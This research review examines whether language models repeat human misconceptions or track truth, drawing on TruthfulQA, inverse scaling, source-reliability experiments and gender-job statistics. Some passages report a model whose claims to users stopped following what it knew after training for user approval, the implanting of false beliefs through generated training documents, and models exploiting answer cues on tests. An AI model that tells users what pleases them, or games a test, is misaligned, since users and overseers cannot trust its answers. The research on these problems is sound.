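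His mathematics may even overstate the pull toward truth for this kind of question. A model that learns to multiply can work out the answer to a problem it has never seen, but no such rule gives a country's immigrant share. Regional totals and figures for neighbouring countries can help a model estimate it, but much less than the rules of algebra help with a calculation.

Krestnikov also tested ordinary text from Wikipedia. In one version he made the same substitutions throughout, so "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text gave the true paragraph the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not filter out this consistent falsehood either. The result for random substitutions can't be interpreted, because there are far too many possible false paragraphs to add up their probabilities.

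Krestnikov's experiments leave out two things that could matter a great deal for real beliefs. His largest model is far smaller than current assistants and had no post-training, and he makes no claims about commercial models. His training texts also gave no sign of who wrote each solution, whereas real text is full of such signs. A model that can use them could favour the correct figure even when most people get it wrong.

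### Passages are not people

A model can give the true answer because knowledgeable people write more. Suppose 5% of a country's people know that the immigrant share is 14%, and the other 95% believe it is 30%. If each person in the 5% writes about the subject twenty times as often as each of the others, the 5% produce 51% of the passages, and 14% becomes the most likely answer. A survey would still find a typical human answer of 30%. The model would have a truth weight of 1 on a clearly divergent question, even though it only matched frequencies and picked the most common answer.

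People tend to write about what they know, which Cunningham calls specialisation, so a model that predicts the typical written answer will sound like a hydrologist on water, an entomologist on bugs and an astrologer on astrology. He expects specialisation to fail to make answers accurate on conspiracy theories, partisan issues and pseudoscience, where the people who write the most may be the least accurate. When he asked GPT-4 in October 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as if they were facts.

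Abreu and colleagues derive the condition for two experts, a and b. For the model to beat both, the following average over the test questions must be positive:

average of [(score of a − score of b) × (a's share of the text − b's share of the text)] > 0

The expert who is better on a question should also tend to be the one who writes about it. The simulations varied how strictly experts kept to their own subjects. Even when each expert had only 1% of the facts right, a model trained on enough of them reached nearly perfect accuracy, as long as the experts wrote mostly about what they knew.

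They also tried questions that no single expert could answer, because each required two facts from different experts. A one-billion-parameter model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right.

### A vote with weights

A plain count of passages is too crude to describe an assistant's answers. A more plausible account is a weighted vote, in which a passage counts for more if it is relevant to the question and resembles sources that have been accurate:

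support for an answer = sum, over the passages that give it, of relevance × reliability

Giving some passages more weight can reverse the result of a count. If the 5% who know the immigrant share write ten times as often as others, they produce about 34% of the passages. Counting each of their passages twice would give them a majority. Post-training could supply such weights by rewarding answers that raters or programs judge to be correct, which would strengthen whatever features those answers share with reliable text.

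On this account, an assistant that replies immediately usually hasn't examined the evidence. It can state that Fermat's Last Theorem is true because mathematicians have written so, and most people who know the theorem accept it for the same reason. Any justification it produces afterwards isn't the reason for its answer. If it reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning is more likely to determine the answer, though a model can write out steps that it doesn't follow.

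This account is a conjecture about how quick answers arise, and no experiment tests it as a whole. It can't be complete, because models can solve elementary arithmetic problems without writing out any steps, even when the problems appear nowhere in their training text and so have no earlier answers to count. A model might also recognise that a claim is plausible, or put facts together during training, as people sometimes do without noticing. Like every method that pools human judgments, the weighted vote can't remove an error that nearly all its sources share. The account does explain how a model could beat the typical human answer on a divergent question without checking anything.

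### How a model could learn which sources are reliable

Most training text has no label marking it as true or false, so a model has to get its reliability weights from something else. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that accurate writers resemble each other. For example, news agencies and health authorities share a formal style and agree on many facts. A model trained to predict their text could group them into a "truthful persona" and, once it recognises the persona, continue with the kind of statement such writers make. This would work even on a subject where the model has never seen evidence that those writers are right.

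The researchers' main evidence comes from Alpaca, an early assistant from 2023. They trained it on truthful answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, then tested it on the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts. Its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered the rate to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions brought no such improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the result. Because the fact that blood type doesn't affect personality gives a model no information about climate, the researchers conclude that training made Alpaca answer more often as a truthful writer would.

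The effect could come partly from the test's format. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many of the questions rest on a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and a model could learn to say "no" instead of learning to answer truthfully. On a separate set of misconceptions, human raters judged 54% of the answers truthful before the training and 59% after it, a difference well within the margin of error. Training on false answers did carry over to that set, lowering the rate to 31%.

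The researchers also tested where the persona comes from by training a model on arithmetic equations produced by simulated writers. Each symbol in the equations had a true meaning and a false one. In one version, some writers were accurate about nearly every symbol and others about almost none. The model correctly predicted that a writer who had been accurate about three symbols would be accurate about a fourth. In the other version, each writer was accurate about a different set of symbols, and the model made no consistent prediction. It even predicted that the most accurate writer would be wrong about the fourth symbol, because the most similar writer in its training data had been wrong about it.

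For statistical beliefs, this suggests that a model could give the census figure on immigration because the census bureau is accurate elsewhere. It also implies the model would repeat an error that the bureau shares with similar sources. The simulation made the task easier than it is in practice, because a label identified the writer of every equation. Joshi and colleagues also say they don't know which features define the persona, so a model may be following a formal tone instead of accuracy.

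Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that how reliable a source has been can affect how much a model later learns from it. They replaced the names of famous people with invented aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that linked aliases to people. A random string of letters marked each statement. One string always marked correct links and another always marked wrong ones, and the model could learn which was which from questions and answers elsewhere in the data.

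The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same two strings but without questions that could reveal which statements were correct. The model made more use of statements marked with the reliable string. The difference was small. It first became noticeable in models with one billion parameters and grew with model size, though larger models also knew more about the people in question, which the task required. However, judging by its answers to direct questions about who an alias stood for, the model learned more from statements with a new string than from those with the reliable one.

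### When the model ignores the source

Later experiments show how easily training overrides signs of unreliability. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 40,000 generated documents all supporting the same false claim, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and its estimates of a bakery's maintenance budget also reflected it. It usually kept such beliefs even when the researchers told it that its training had included something false, or when another model argued against them.

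The model learned claims much less firmly when they contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. In one test, it used this false law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as an error when asked to critique a text. An exaggerated immigration figure doesn't contradict basic science, so a model would probably learn it as readily as the baking temperature if enough consistent documents repeated it.

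Models may learn false claims as true even when the training text explicitly warns that they are false. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained several models, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, on documents that presented claims while stating that they were false. The models learned the claims as true, and did the same with claims labelled as fiction. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the models responded as if the false claims were true 88.6% of the time on average. The effect persisted when the documents appeared to come from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Models trained on such documents still picked the singer Ed Sheeran when asked who would win a race between him and someone who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds.

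This seems to conflict with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding, but the two experiments gave models different reasons to discount a source. In the alias experiment, believing the unreliable source led to wrong predictions elsewhere in the training data. Believing a claim despite a warning attached to the document causes no such errors if nothing else in the training data depends on the claim. Mayne and colleagues report that models can learn to represent a claim as false, but that this solution is unstable under further training. A misconception about immigration falls between the two experiments, since the web also contains the correct figure, though perhaps far from the passages that repeat the wrong one.

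Researchers have also placed conflicting sources directly in the prompt, where a model can compare them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models and found that they favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse that preference. A model that favours credible sources can therefore still follow the more frequent claim, as happened when Krestnikov made a false rule more common than the correct one.

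None of the models in *The SMeL Test* (2025) consistently chose the trustworthy source when two sources contradicted each other. Llama models favoured the earlier source, and GPT-4o often favoured the last one.

A model may choose wrongly because it misjudges how reliable a source is, or because it judges correctly but fails to act on that judgment, according to the review of research in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026). *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) isolates the second problem by stating the source's reliability in the prompt. Two models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, answered multiple-choice questions after reading which option a predictor had chosen. Both shifted toward the predictor's choice even when the prompt gave its accuracy as 0%, which, taken literally, rules that choice out. They also shifted more at a stated accuracy of 1% than at 5%.

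### Tracing an answer to its documents

Data attribution means identifying the training documents behind a model's answer. It would be the most direct way to find out whether an answer of 30% comes from public guesses or official tables. Many methods estimate how much each document changed the model's parameters in a direction that made the answer more likely. Simpler methods search for documents that share words with the question and answer.

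*DATE-LM* (2025) compared the two approaches on simple facts. It added ten supporting examples per fact to the training data, plus 5,000 irrelevant examples in total, and measured how many of a fact's supporting examples each method ranked in its top 50. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, word matching found 87% of them. The best method based on the model's internal representations found 37%, and methods based on changes to its parameters found 26% or less.

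Even a close word match doesn't establish where an answer came from, because a document can state a fact without having influenced the model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) also cites work in which influential examples supported an answer without stating it, by making a type of answer or a particular name more likely. For the immigration item, articles that describe immigration as very high could push a model toward 30% without containing that number, so a search for "30%" would miss them.

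In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) designed a test that penalises methods for relying on resemblance. They continued training models on invented encyclopedia articles, so they knew which article contained each answer. They also wrote decoys on the same topics with the crucial facts removed. When questions were disguised, for example as role-play, their method placed the right article in its top ten an average of 13 percentage points more often than the best alternative.

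An invented article is useful because the answer appears in one known place. The immigrant share of a large country may appear in thousands of documents, some correct, some outdated and some quoting a public guess to correct it. A passage that corrects a guess contains both 14% and 30%, so even researchers who found it could not tell from the passage alone which figure the model had taken from it.

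## Popular misconceptions, model size and tuning

The first large-scale test of whether language models repeat human errors used questions about popular misconceptions. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories including health, law, finance and politics. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. In several model families, the largest models were the least truthful.

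The questions target false statements that are likely in the text a model learned from, which Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods. GPT-3's answer that 1241 × 123 is 14812 is an ordinary mistake, because hardly anyone has written that. Its answer that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis is probably an imitative falsehood. A larger model predicts its training text better, so it should make fewer ordinary mistakes but repeat more imitative falsehoods. Lin and colleagues call worse performance in larger models "inverse scaling".

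### More answers, and more false ones

In this test, an answer counts as truthful if it states nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" every time would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. The table shows their results for GPT-3 with its standard prompt.

| Parameters | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Truthful and informative (%) |
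|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |

Truthfulness fell by almost half, mainly because the larger models gave fewer evasive or irrelevant answers. For example, the smallest model's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. The largest model gave more false answers because it gave more informative answers, about 19% of which were true, compared with about 20% of the smallest model's.

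Evasion can't explain the whole decline, however. In a multiple-choice version, Lin and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to prepared true and false answers. Larger models did worse there too, and none did significantly better than guessing.

The human score of 94% came from one participant who answered 250 questions with internet access, at about two minutes per question, so it is weak evidence of the typical human answer (H). Lin and colleagues didn't survey the public, so nobody can calculate a truth weight from their data or tell which questions are divergent. GPT-3 answered that the US government caused the 9/11 attacks, which is unlikely to be the most common answer in a survey of Americans. The question asked who "really" caused them, and that word may have made a conspiracy theorist's reply more likely. The test therefore measures whether models repeat falsehoods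 found in text, including some that most people reject.

### What the control questions rule out

Larger models might have failed because the questions were oddly worded, rather than because of misconceptions. To check, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in the questions to turn them into ordinary trivia or common sense. Replacing "mirror" with "window", for example, would keep the form of the question but remove the superstition. On these matched controls, larger models were more truthful in every model family, so the form of the questions doesn't explain why they did worse on the originals.

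They also paraphrased the original questions. The scores barely changed, and the largest models still did worse than smaller ones, so particular phrases in the original questions probably didn't cause the larger models' errors.

The way the researchers chose their questions made the largest GPT-3 look worse than it was, but it did not create the decline in truthfulness with model size. They chose 437 of the questions by testing candidates on that model and keeping only those it didn't consistently answer correctly. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. On those, the average truth score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.26 for the 6.7-billion-parameter version, then rose slightly to 0.28 for the largest. A similar decline appeared in the GPT-Neo and GPT-J family, which the researchers had not used to choose questions.

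Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't rule out weaknesses that depend on meaning. They also didn't count how often each falsehood appears in the training text. The evidence that models learned the falsehoods by imitation is therefore strong but indirect.

### How the trend reversed

Lin and colleagues later added results from newer models, and in three families of these models, scores on the multiple-choice version rose again at the largest sizes. The three included InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human preferences, and Gopher, a DeepMind model trained on text filtered more heavily for quality. The gains were small. If InstructGPT's scores had kept rising along a straight line, a model with 10²⁰ parameters, more than 500 million times as many as GPT-3, would have scored only 48%. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress than this, since the line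 was based on three points per model.

Other tasks showed similar reversals. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a contest for tasks on which models do worse as training computation increases, and awarded prizes to 11 of 99 entries. Performance on several of the winning tasks later turned out to be U-shaped, falling at first and then improving in still larger models. The researchers attributed only one of the 11 reversals, on a test of logical inference, to imitation of bad patterns in the training text. More often, the larger models repeated a memorised phrase instead of following instructions, or solved an easier task that resembled the real one.

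In January 2025, the TruthfulQA team reported in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models were often the most truthful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) probably came close to human performance on a new version with two answers per question. Inverse scaling had also disappeared among recent base models, though the team was unsure whether this held on the new version or when models write their own answers.

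Scores from 2026 are harder to interpret. Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA (Score)* (2026), a leaderboard that collects results from elsewhere, lists Qwen3-235B at 81.9 and the smaller Qwen3-32B at 73.4. But Qwen3.5-35B, from the next generation, scores 79.9 with about a seventh of the parameters of Qwen3-235B, so much of the progress comes from something other than size. Another leaderboard listed a top score of 66.9% in May 2026, for a model with 8 billion parameters. The two leaderboards probably use different versions or scoring rules, so their scores can't be compared.

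### Size or tuning?

Comparing base and tuned models of the same size separates the effect of tuning from the effect of size. Anthropic made this comparison in 2021 using a tuning method called context distillation. It gave a model a prompt that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless answers, then trained the model to answer that way without the prompt. According to Lin and colleagues, the tuned models improved at the largest sizes, but the untuned models got worse with size, as GPT-3 had.

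*DHI* (2026) allows a similar comparison using average multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA. At 7 billion parameters, tuning added about nine points, from 30.9 for the base model to 40.1 for the chat model. Increasing the chat model's size to 70 billion parameters added only about two more, for a score of 42.2. The sizes match those of Llama 2, a model family from 2023, so the relative gains may differ in current models.

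In its 2025 update, the TruthfulQA team found the same pattern across many models. Base models scored well below chat models that did equally well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. The team says the score depends on both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation", which post-training can strengthen. If every developer trained its models to be equally truthful, the remaining differences in score would mostly reflect knowledge, and larger models would again score higher.

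A prompt can change the score a great deal without altering any parameters. With instructions that encouraged truthfulness, the largest GPT-3 answered 58% of questions truthfully, up from 20%. With a prompt that encouraged falsehoods, its score fell to 12.5%. For its score to change this much, the model must have learned more than one answer to many of the questions, or at least when to avoid answering.

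Much of the improvement came from GPT-3 giving fewer informative answers. The truthful prompt cut their share from 98% to 63%, while the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. GPT-3 was also somewhat more accurate when it did answer, since about 34% of its informative answers were true, compared with 19% under the standard prompt.

Scores also depend on things other than size and tuning. Gopher's scores rose with size even though it was a base model, possibly because its training text was more heavily filtered. In the weighted vote described earlier, filtering removes some of the unreliable passages, while prompts and tuning could change how much the remaining ones count.

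### Truth or the approval of raters

Higher scores after tuning don't establish that a model has learned to follow the truth. Post-training rewards answers that raters approve, and raters can usually look up the correct answer to a famous misconception. In the comments on *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a critique of the TruthfulQA benchmark, a reader counted the benchmark's listed sources and found that about 60% were Wikipedia pages. A model could therefore score well by repeating encyclopedia answers, which would also please a careful rater. TruthfulQA can't be used to separate these explanations, because the true, published and approved answers are usually the same.

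*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined a case where truth and approval could diverge. A model received information that was positive, negative or unknown, then made a claim. After training on human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction, the association between the information and the claims, measured by Cramér's V, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Cramér's V is 0 when the claims are unrelated to the information and 1 when they match it perfectly.

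When the researchers estimated the model's beliefs with multiple-choice questions, they found that those beliefs had not deteriorated in the same way as its claims. The training seems to have made what the model told the user depend less on what it could identify as true.

This does not contradict the gains on TruthfulQA. A rater judging an answer about knuckle-cracking has no obvious reason to prefer the myth and can look it up, whereas someone who wants reassurance may reward a false answer. Showing that tuning teaches truth in general would require testing models on questions that raters usually get wrong, such as those where many people make the same mistake and few think to check.

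### Problems with the test

Some of the questions don't test human misconceptions. When asked "Are you conscious?", GPT-J answered "Yes, I am", which Lin and colleagues marked as false, although it would be true for nearly any person who wrote text on the web. *DISCO* (2025) describes a question about which company makes the "objectively best razor". The accepted answer is that there is no objectively correct answer, and a model that replies "Gillette" may be repeating an advertising slogan.

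Other labels depend on the date, such as the answer to whether more than 20% of Americans have passports. The updated version removed outdated questions and corrected typing errors. In the original study, an outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample of the answers. Disagreement at that rate matters little for the gap between 58% and 94%, but it could change the order of models that all score around 80%. Wrong labels can even create inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues note that swapping the labels on simple true-or-false questions would almost certainly make larger models appear worse, so they had people check the answers to the winning tasks.

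The wording of the answer options can also reveal which one is correct. In the original multiple-choice version, wrong options were often paraphrases of each other. Only one option could be correct, so a model could rule out any two that meant the same thing. Turner and Kurzeja found in 2025 that a small classifier could use such patterns to come close to the best published scores without seeing the questions.

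The TruthfulQA team responded with the two-answer version. The team argued that past scores were probably valid because nearly all models did better with two options than with more, which suggests that the extra options hadn't provided useful hints. This argument is weak because guessing is right half the time with two options, but only about a fifth of the time with five or six.

Even the new version contains cues. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reduced each answer to six features, such as its length and the number of negative and hedging words. A simple statistical model using only these features correctly classified 68.9% of answers as true or false. Removing the count of negative words lowered that to 62.5%. The correct reply to a misconception is often "no", so this cue comes partly from the subject itself, but it still raises the score of a model that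 tends to choose denials whatever the question.

Namjoo and colleagues also cite a language model that reached 83% after training on the answers alone. That figure is less damaging than it looks, because the model may have relied partly on knowledge of the world, which the six features do not contain. For example, "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot" can be recognised as true without the question.

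The researchers removed the pairs of answers with the strongest cues. In the remaining 476 pairs, the six features classified only 52.2% of the answers correctly, close to chance. The 14 models ranked in a similar order as before, with a rank correlation of 0.915, which suggests that the cues had not determined most of the original ranking. But all 14 were open models with at most 14 billion parameters. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* tested 27 models on 15 sets of questions and found that those trained to reason in steps were especially good at exploiting the answer options. Cues could therefore matter more for recent models.

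Contamination is harder to remove. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. Across the 12 benchmarks they examined, such items tended to raise accuracy. A model that has memorised the answers can score well without learning anything general about misconceptions. The 476 cleaned pairs have the same problem because they come from the same public source.

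Contamination can also be mistaken for an effect of model size. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared 15 models on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The leading models appeared 35.8% better than the small ones, but their advantage fell to 8.9% on questions settled after every model's training cutoff. Many of the leading models had later cutoffs, so their training data could have included outcomes from after the small models' data ended. Questions about misconceptions have no settlement date, but the benchmark has had more time to enter a newer model's training data.

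New questions avoid this problem, at least until they spread online. Namjoo and colleagues made two sets of 131 questions, which a language model wrote and people checked. In one set, the false answers had the negative words, hedges and greater length typical of true answers in TruthfulQA. Classifiers trained on the original benchmark often chose these false answers. One that used internal data from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters picked the true answer only 27% of the time, and 45% after training on the cleaned pairs. On the other set, which had naturally written answers, the same classifier scored 63% and 61%, respectively. Letting models write their own answers and comparing those with a reference answer removes the cues from options, but someone still has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

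### When models are wrong, are they wrong like people?

Wrong answers test more directly whether models follow people, provided researchers know which wrong answers people choose. The chance level used earlier for four-option questions, a match in a third of cases, is too low if models tend to pick certain letters. Suppose A is always the correct answer, and two models that miss a question pick C 70% of the time and B and D 15% each, whatever the question. When both miss, they will give the same wrong answer 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), even if they share no misconceptions.

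*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) corrects for this with a permutation test. The test shuffles each model's wrong answers among the questions, then counts how often the models' shuffled answers match. Repeating this many times shows how much agreement letter preferences alone would produce. The same method could compare a model with people by shuffling the model's wrong answers and counting how often they match the answers people choose most often.

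The exam study by Liu and colleagues also avoided letter preferences in another way. The matches described earlier came from models that saw all four options and chose a letter. The researchers also showed models only the question and measured the probability they assigned to the text of each option. With this method, matches with the students' most common mistake were much closer to chance.

| Qwen model | Wrong answers out of 3,202 | Matches with students' favourite mistake, by letter (%) | Matches, by text (%) | Favourite mistake as share of all questions, by letter (%) |
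|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1,781 | 51.6 | 39.0 | 28.7 |
| 3 billion | 1,078 | 55.9 | 41.9 | 18.8 |
| 14 billion | 561 | 58.6 | 42.9 | 10.3 |
| 72 billion | 435 | 59.3 | 42.6 | 8.1 |

The gap between the two methods has at least two possible explanations. Models and students may share a preference for certain letters, or a wrong option may be tempting only when it appears beside the others. Liu and colleagues favour the second explanation because students also compare options before choosing. Measuring the likelihood of the text can also mislead, since a common phrase may score highly even when it is a poor answer.

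The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how often each model chose the students' favourite mistake across all questions. This fell from 28.7% for the smallest model to 8.1% for the largest, although the largest model's remaining errors were slightly more like those of students. A model that was becoming a better copy of the typical student would probably not show such a fall, unless most students already got the questions right. On average, 60.5% of students did, while the largest model was right on 86% of questions.

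That is evidence against plain copying, but Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for divergent questions, where one wrong option was more popular than the correct one. Those questions would distinguish a model that tracks the truth from one that follows the typical student, which would get them all wrong.

Tuning had a less expected effect on how closely models' errors matched students' errors. The researchers measured the correlation between the probabilities that models gave to the three wrong options and the shares of students who chose them. Using the probabilities of the answer letters, the correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.37 among models with at least 7 billion parameters. Tuned models generally had higher correlations than their base versions, especially at larger sizes. Tuning may therefore make the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers more like students' choices,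 even if it also helps the model avoid those answers.

### When models agree with each other

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agreement between models indicates that an answer is correct. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. Their accuracy ranged from 0.577 to 0.905, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring highest. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

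The researchers then took a majority vote of the 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, better than the average model, at about 75%, but worse than each of the best four. If the models had been equally accurate on every question and made independent errors, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority still often chose a wrong one. Voting removed scattered mistakes but kept those that many models shared, as in the earlier examples of training on many people's answers.

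The 87% figure has no chance level for comparison, and that level may be well above a third. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is automatically 100% whenever only one model fails, and it averages 67% when two fail and choose at random. The vote result doesn't depend on how the researchers calculated agreement, so it is better evidence that the errors overlap.

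*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. Pairs of more accurate models were more likely to choose the same answer when both were wrong. In one case, models from Google and a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. Such a close match suggests a shared origin more than a popular misconception.

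Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 4%. A correlation of 0.36 raises that overlap to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces it to 8.2%. If each model instead accepted 10% of false claims, the overlap would be 4.2% even at a correlation of 0.36.

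Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small benefit in practice. They tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

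Some of the errors the researchers found are plainly not popular beliefs. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and hardly any adult would make that mistake. When two models' written answers both accepted a false claim, both models had also accepted the opposite, true claim in 30% to 78% of cases, depending on the test.

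In the Colombian study, Manrique and colleagues use the term "shared misconceptions" for the errors that models had in common, but their review of the hardest questions suggests more ordinary causes for many of them. Some questions were about a document that the models hadn't received, and one was about a 2024 court ruling that may have been too recent to be in their training data. Models also tended to choose a specific, plausible option when the correct answer was "both" or "none of the above". One question had a faulty option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The researchers didn't record which wrong options Colombian lawyers or members of the public would choose, so we can't tell from their data whether people tend to make the same mistakes.

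## Beliefs about groups compared with official statistics

Research on gender and jobs has measures of both the true value (T) and the typical human answer (H), which tests of misconceptions usually lack. Employment statistics give T, and surveys of how people see each job give a version of H. An early study found models closer to people's perceptions than to the employment statistics. Later studies disagree, partly because they gave the models different tasks.

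### Pronouns and jobs

In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models from that year ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. Each of the 15 sentences paired a job that people see as male with one that people see as female. The researchers swapped the positions of the jobs and used both "he" and "she". On average, the models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he".

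The models could match "she" to a doctor. When the sentence named the people, as in "Mary, the doctor" and "John, the nurse", they linked the pronoun to the right person at least 97% of the time.

For H, the researchers used a 2003 survey in which English speakers rated jobs from 1 to 7 by how male or female they seemed. For T, they used figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They compared both sources with how often the models chose each job, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For "he", tau was 0.67 with the survey ratings and 0.50 with the official figures. For "she", it was 0.49 and 0.46.

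With only 30 jobs, the difference for "she" is too small to mean much. Kotek and colleagues also selected the jobs by their perception ratings, which may have made perceptions better predictors of the models' choices.

They reported that the models exaggerated stereotypes about women's jobs. When the pronoun was "she", the models chose typically female jobs more often, and typically male jobs less often, than either source would predict. But pronoun choice is a poor measure of a model's estimate of a proportion. Suppose a model correctly estimates that women make up 40% of doctors and 90% of nurses. If the doctor and the nurse are equally likely to be late, the probability that "she" refers to the nurse is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. A model that always gives its most likely answer will choose the nurse every time, just as it would if it estimated that no doctors were women.

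The models did answer in nearly this all-or-nothing way, giving the same answer on all three attempts 90% of the time. A model could therefore make exaggerated choices even if its beliefs were accurate. But the calculation also predicts the same exaggeration for "he", which the researchers didn't find. They acknowledge that their measure is indirect and that something other than gender bias might have produced the results.

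### Probabilities instead of choices

Bas read the models' probabilities instead of counting their choices. She gave five OpenAI models a sentence describing someone at work, such as an accountant keeping financial records, and asked for the person's gender in one word. She then compared the probabilities of "male" and "female" with employment statistics, perception ratings and an even split, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

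D = P(male) × ln[P(male) / Q(male)] + P(female) × ln[P(female) / Q(female)]

P is the model's probability and Q is the share in the reference data. The divergence is zero when the two match. For a job in which 60% of workers are men, a model that gives "male" a probability of 50% scores 0.02, and one that gives it 95% scores 0.33.

All five models were closer to the official statistics than to perceptions, the reverse of the earlier result. Their divergence from an even split was 1.9 times their divergence from the statistics for GPT-4o, 2.8 times for GPT-4, 3.5 times for GPT-4o-mini and 4.2 times for GPT-3.5-turbo. These ratios are hard to reconcile with Bas's description of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo as close on both comparisons, so the order of the models is safer to rely on than the size of the gaps.

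The models' closeness to the official statistics shows no trend with size. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest, just ahead of GPT-4o, and GPT-4 was furthest away. The only clear comparison between a larger and a smaller model of the same generation is between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o-mini had nearly twice the divergence.

A model's answers can be closer to official statistics than to people's perceptions even if the model hasn't learned the statistics. Suppose 95% of the workers in a job are men, but people's ratings imply only 80%. A model that has learned only that most of the workers are men, and answers "male" with 100% probability, has a divergence of 0.05 from the statistics and 0.22 from perceptions. Overconfidence alone can therefore make a model look closer to whichever source is more extreme.

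### The gender of invented characters

Another approach is to have a model invent many workers and count how many are women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to begin a story about a person with a given job, 75 times for each of 106 jobs. They inferred each character's gender from the name and compared the results with the 2003 ratings and with official employment figures. The table shows the three model families in which they tested more than one size.

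| Model | Tau with official figures | Tau with perceptions | Men in stories minus men in official figures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.74 | −14 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.61 | 0.69 | −28 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.62 | 0.72 | −17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.56 | 0.64 | −29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.64 | −23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.46 | −18 |
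| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.67 | −22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.57 | −19 |

All ten models' rankings of the jobs were closer to the human ratings than to the official figures. In each family, the largest model's ranking matched both the ratings and the figures less well than the smallest model's did.

Part of the advantage for perceptions may come from the data. The official figures combine writers and authors, for example, while the survey has separate ratings for each. Coarse categories make T less accurate for each job, which favours H. The ratings are also about twenty years older than the employment figures.

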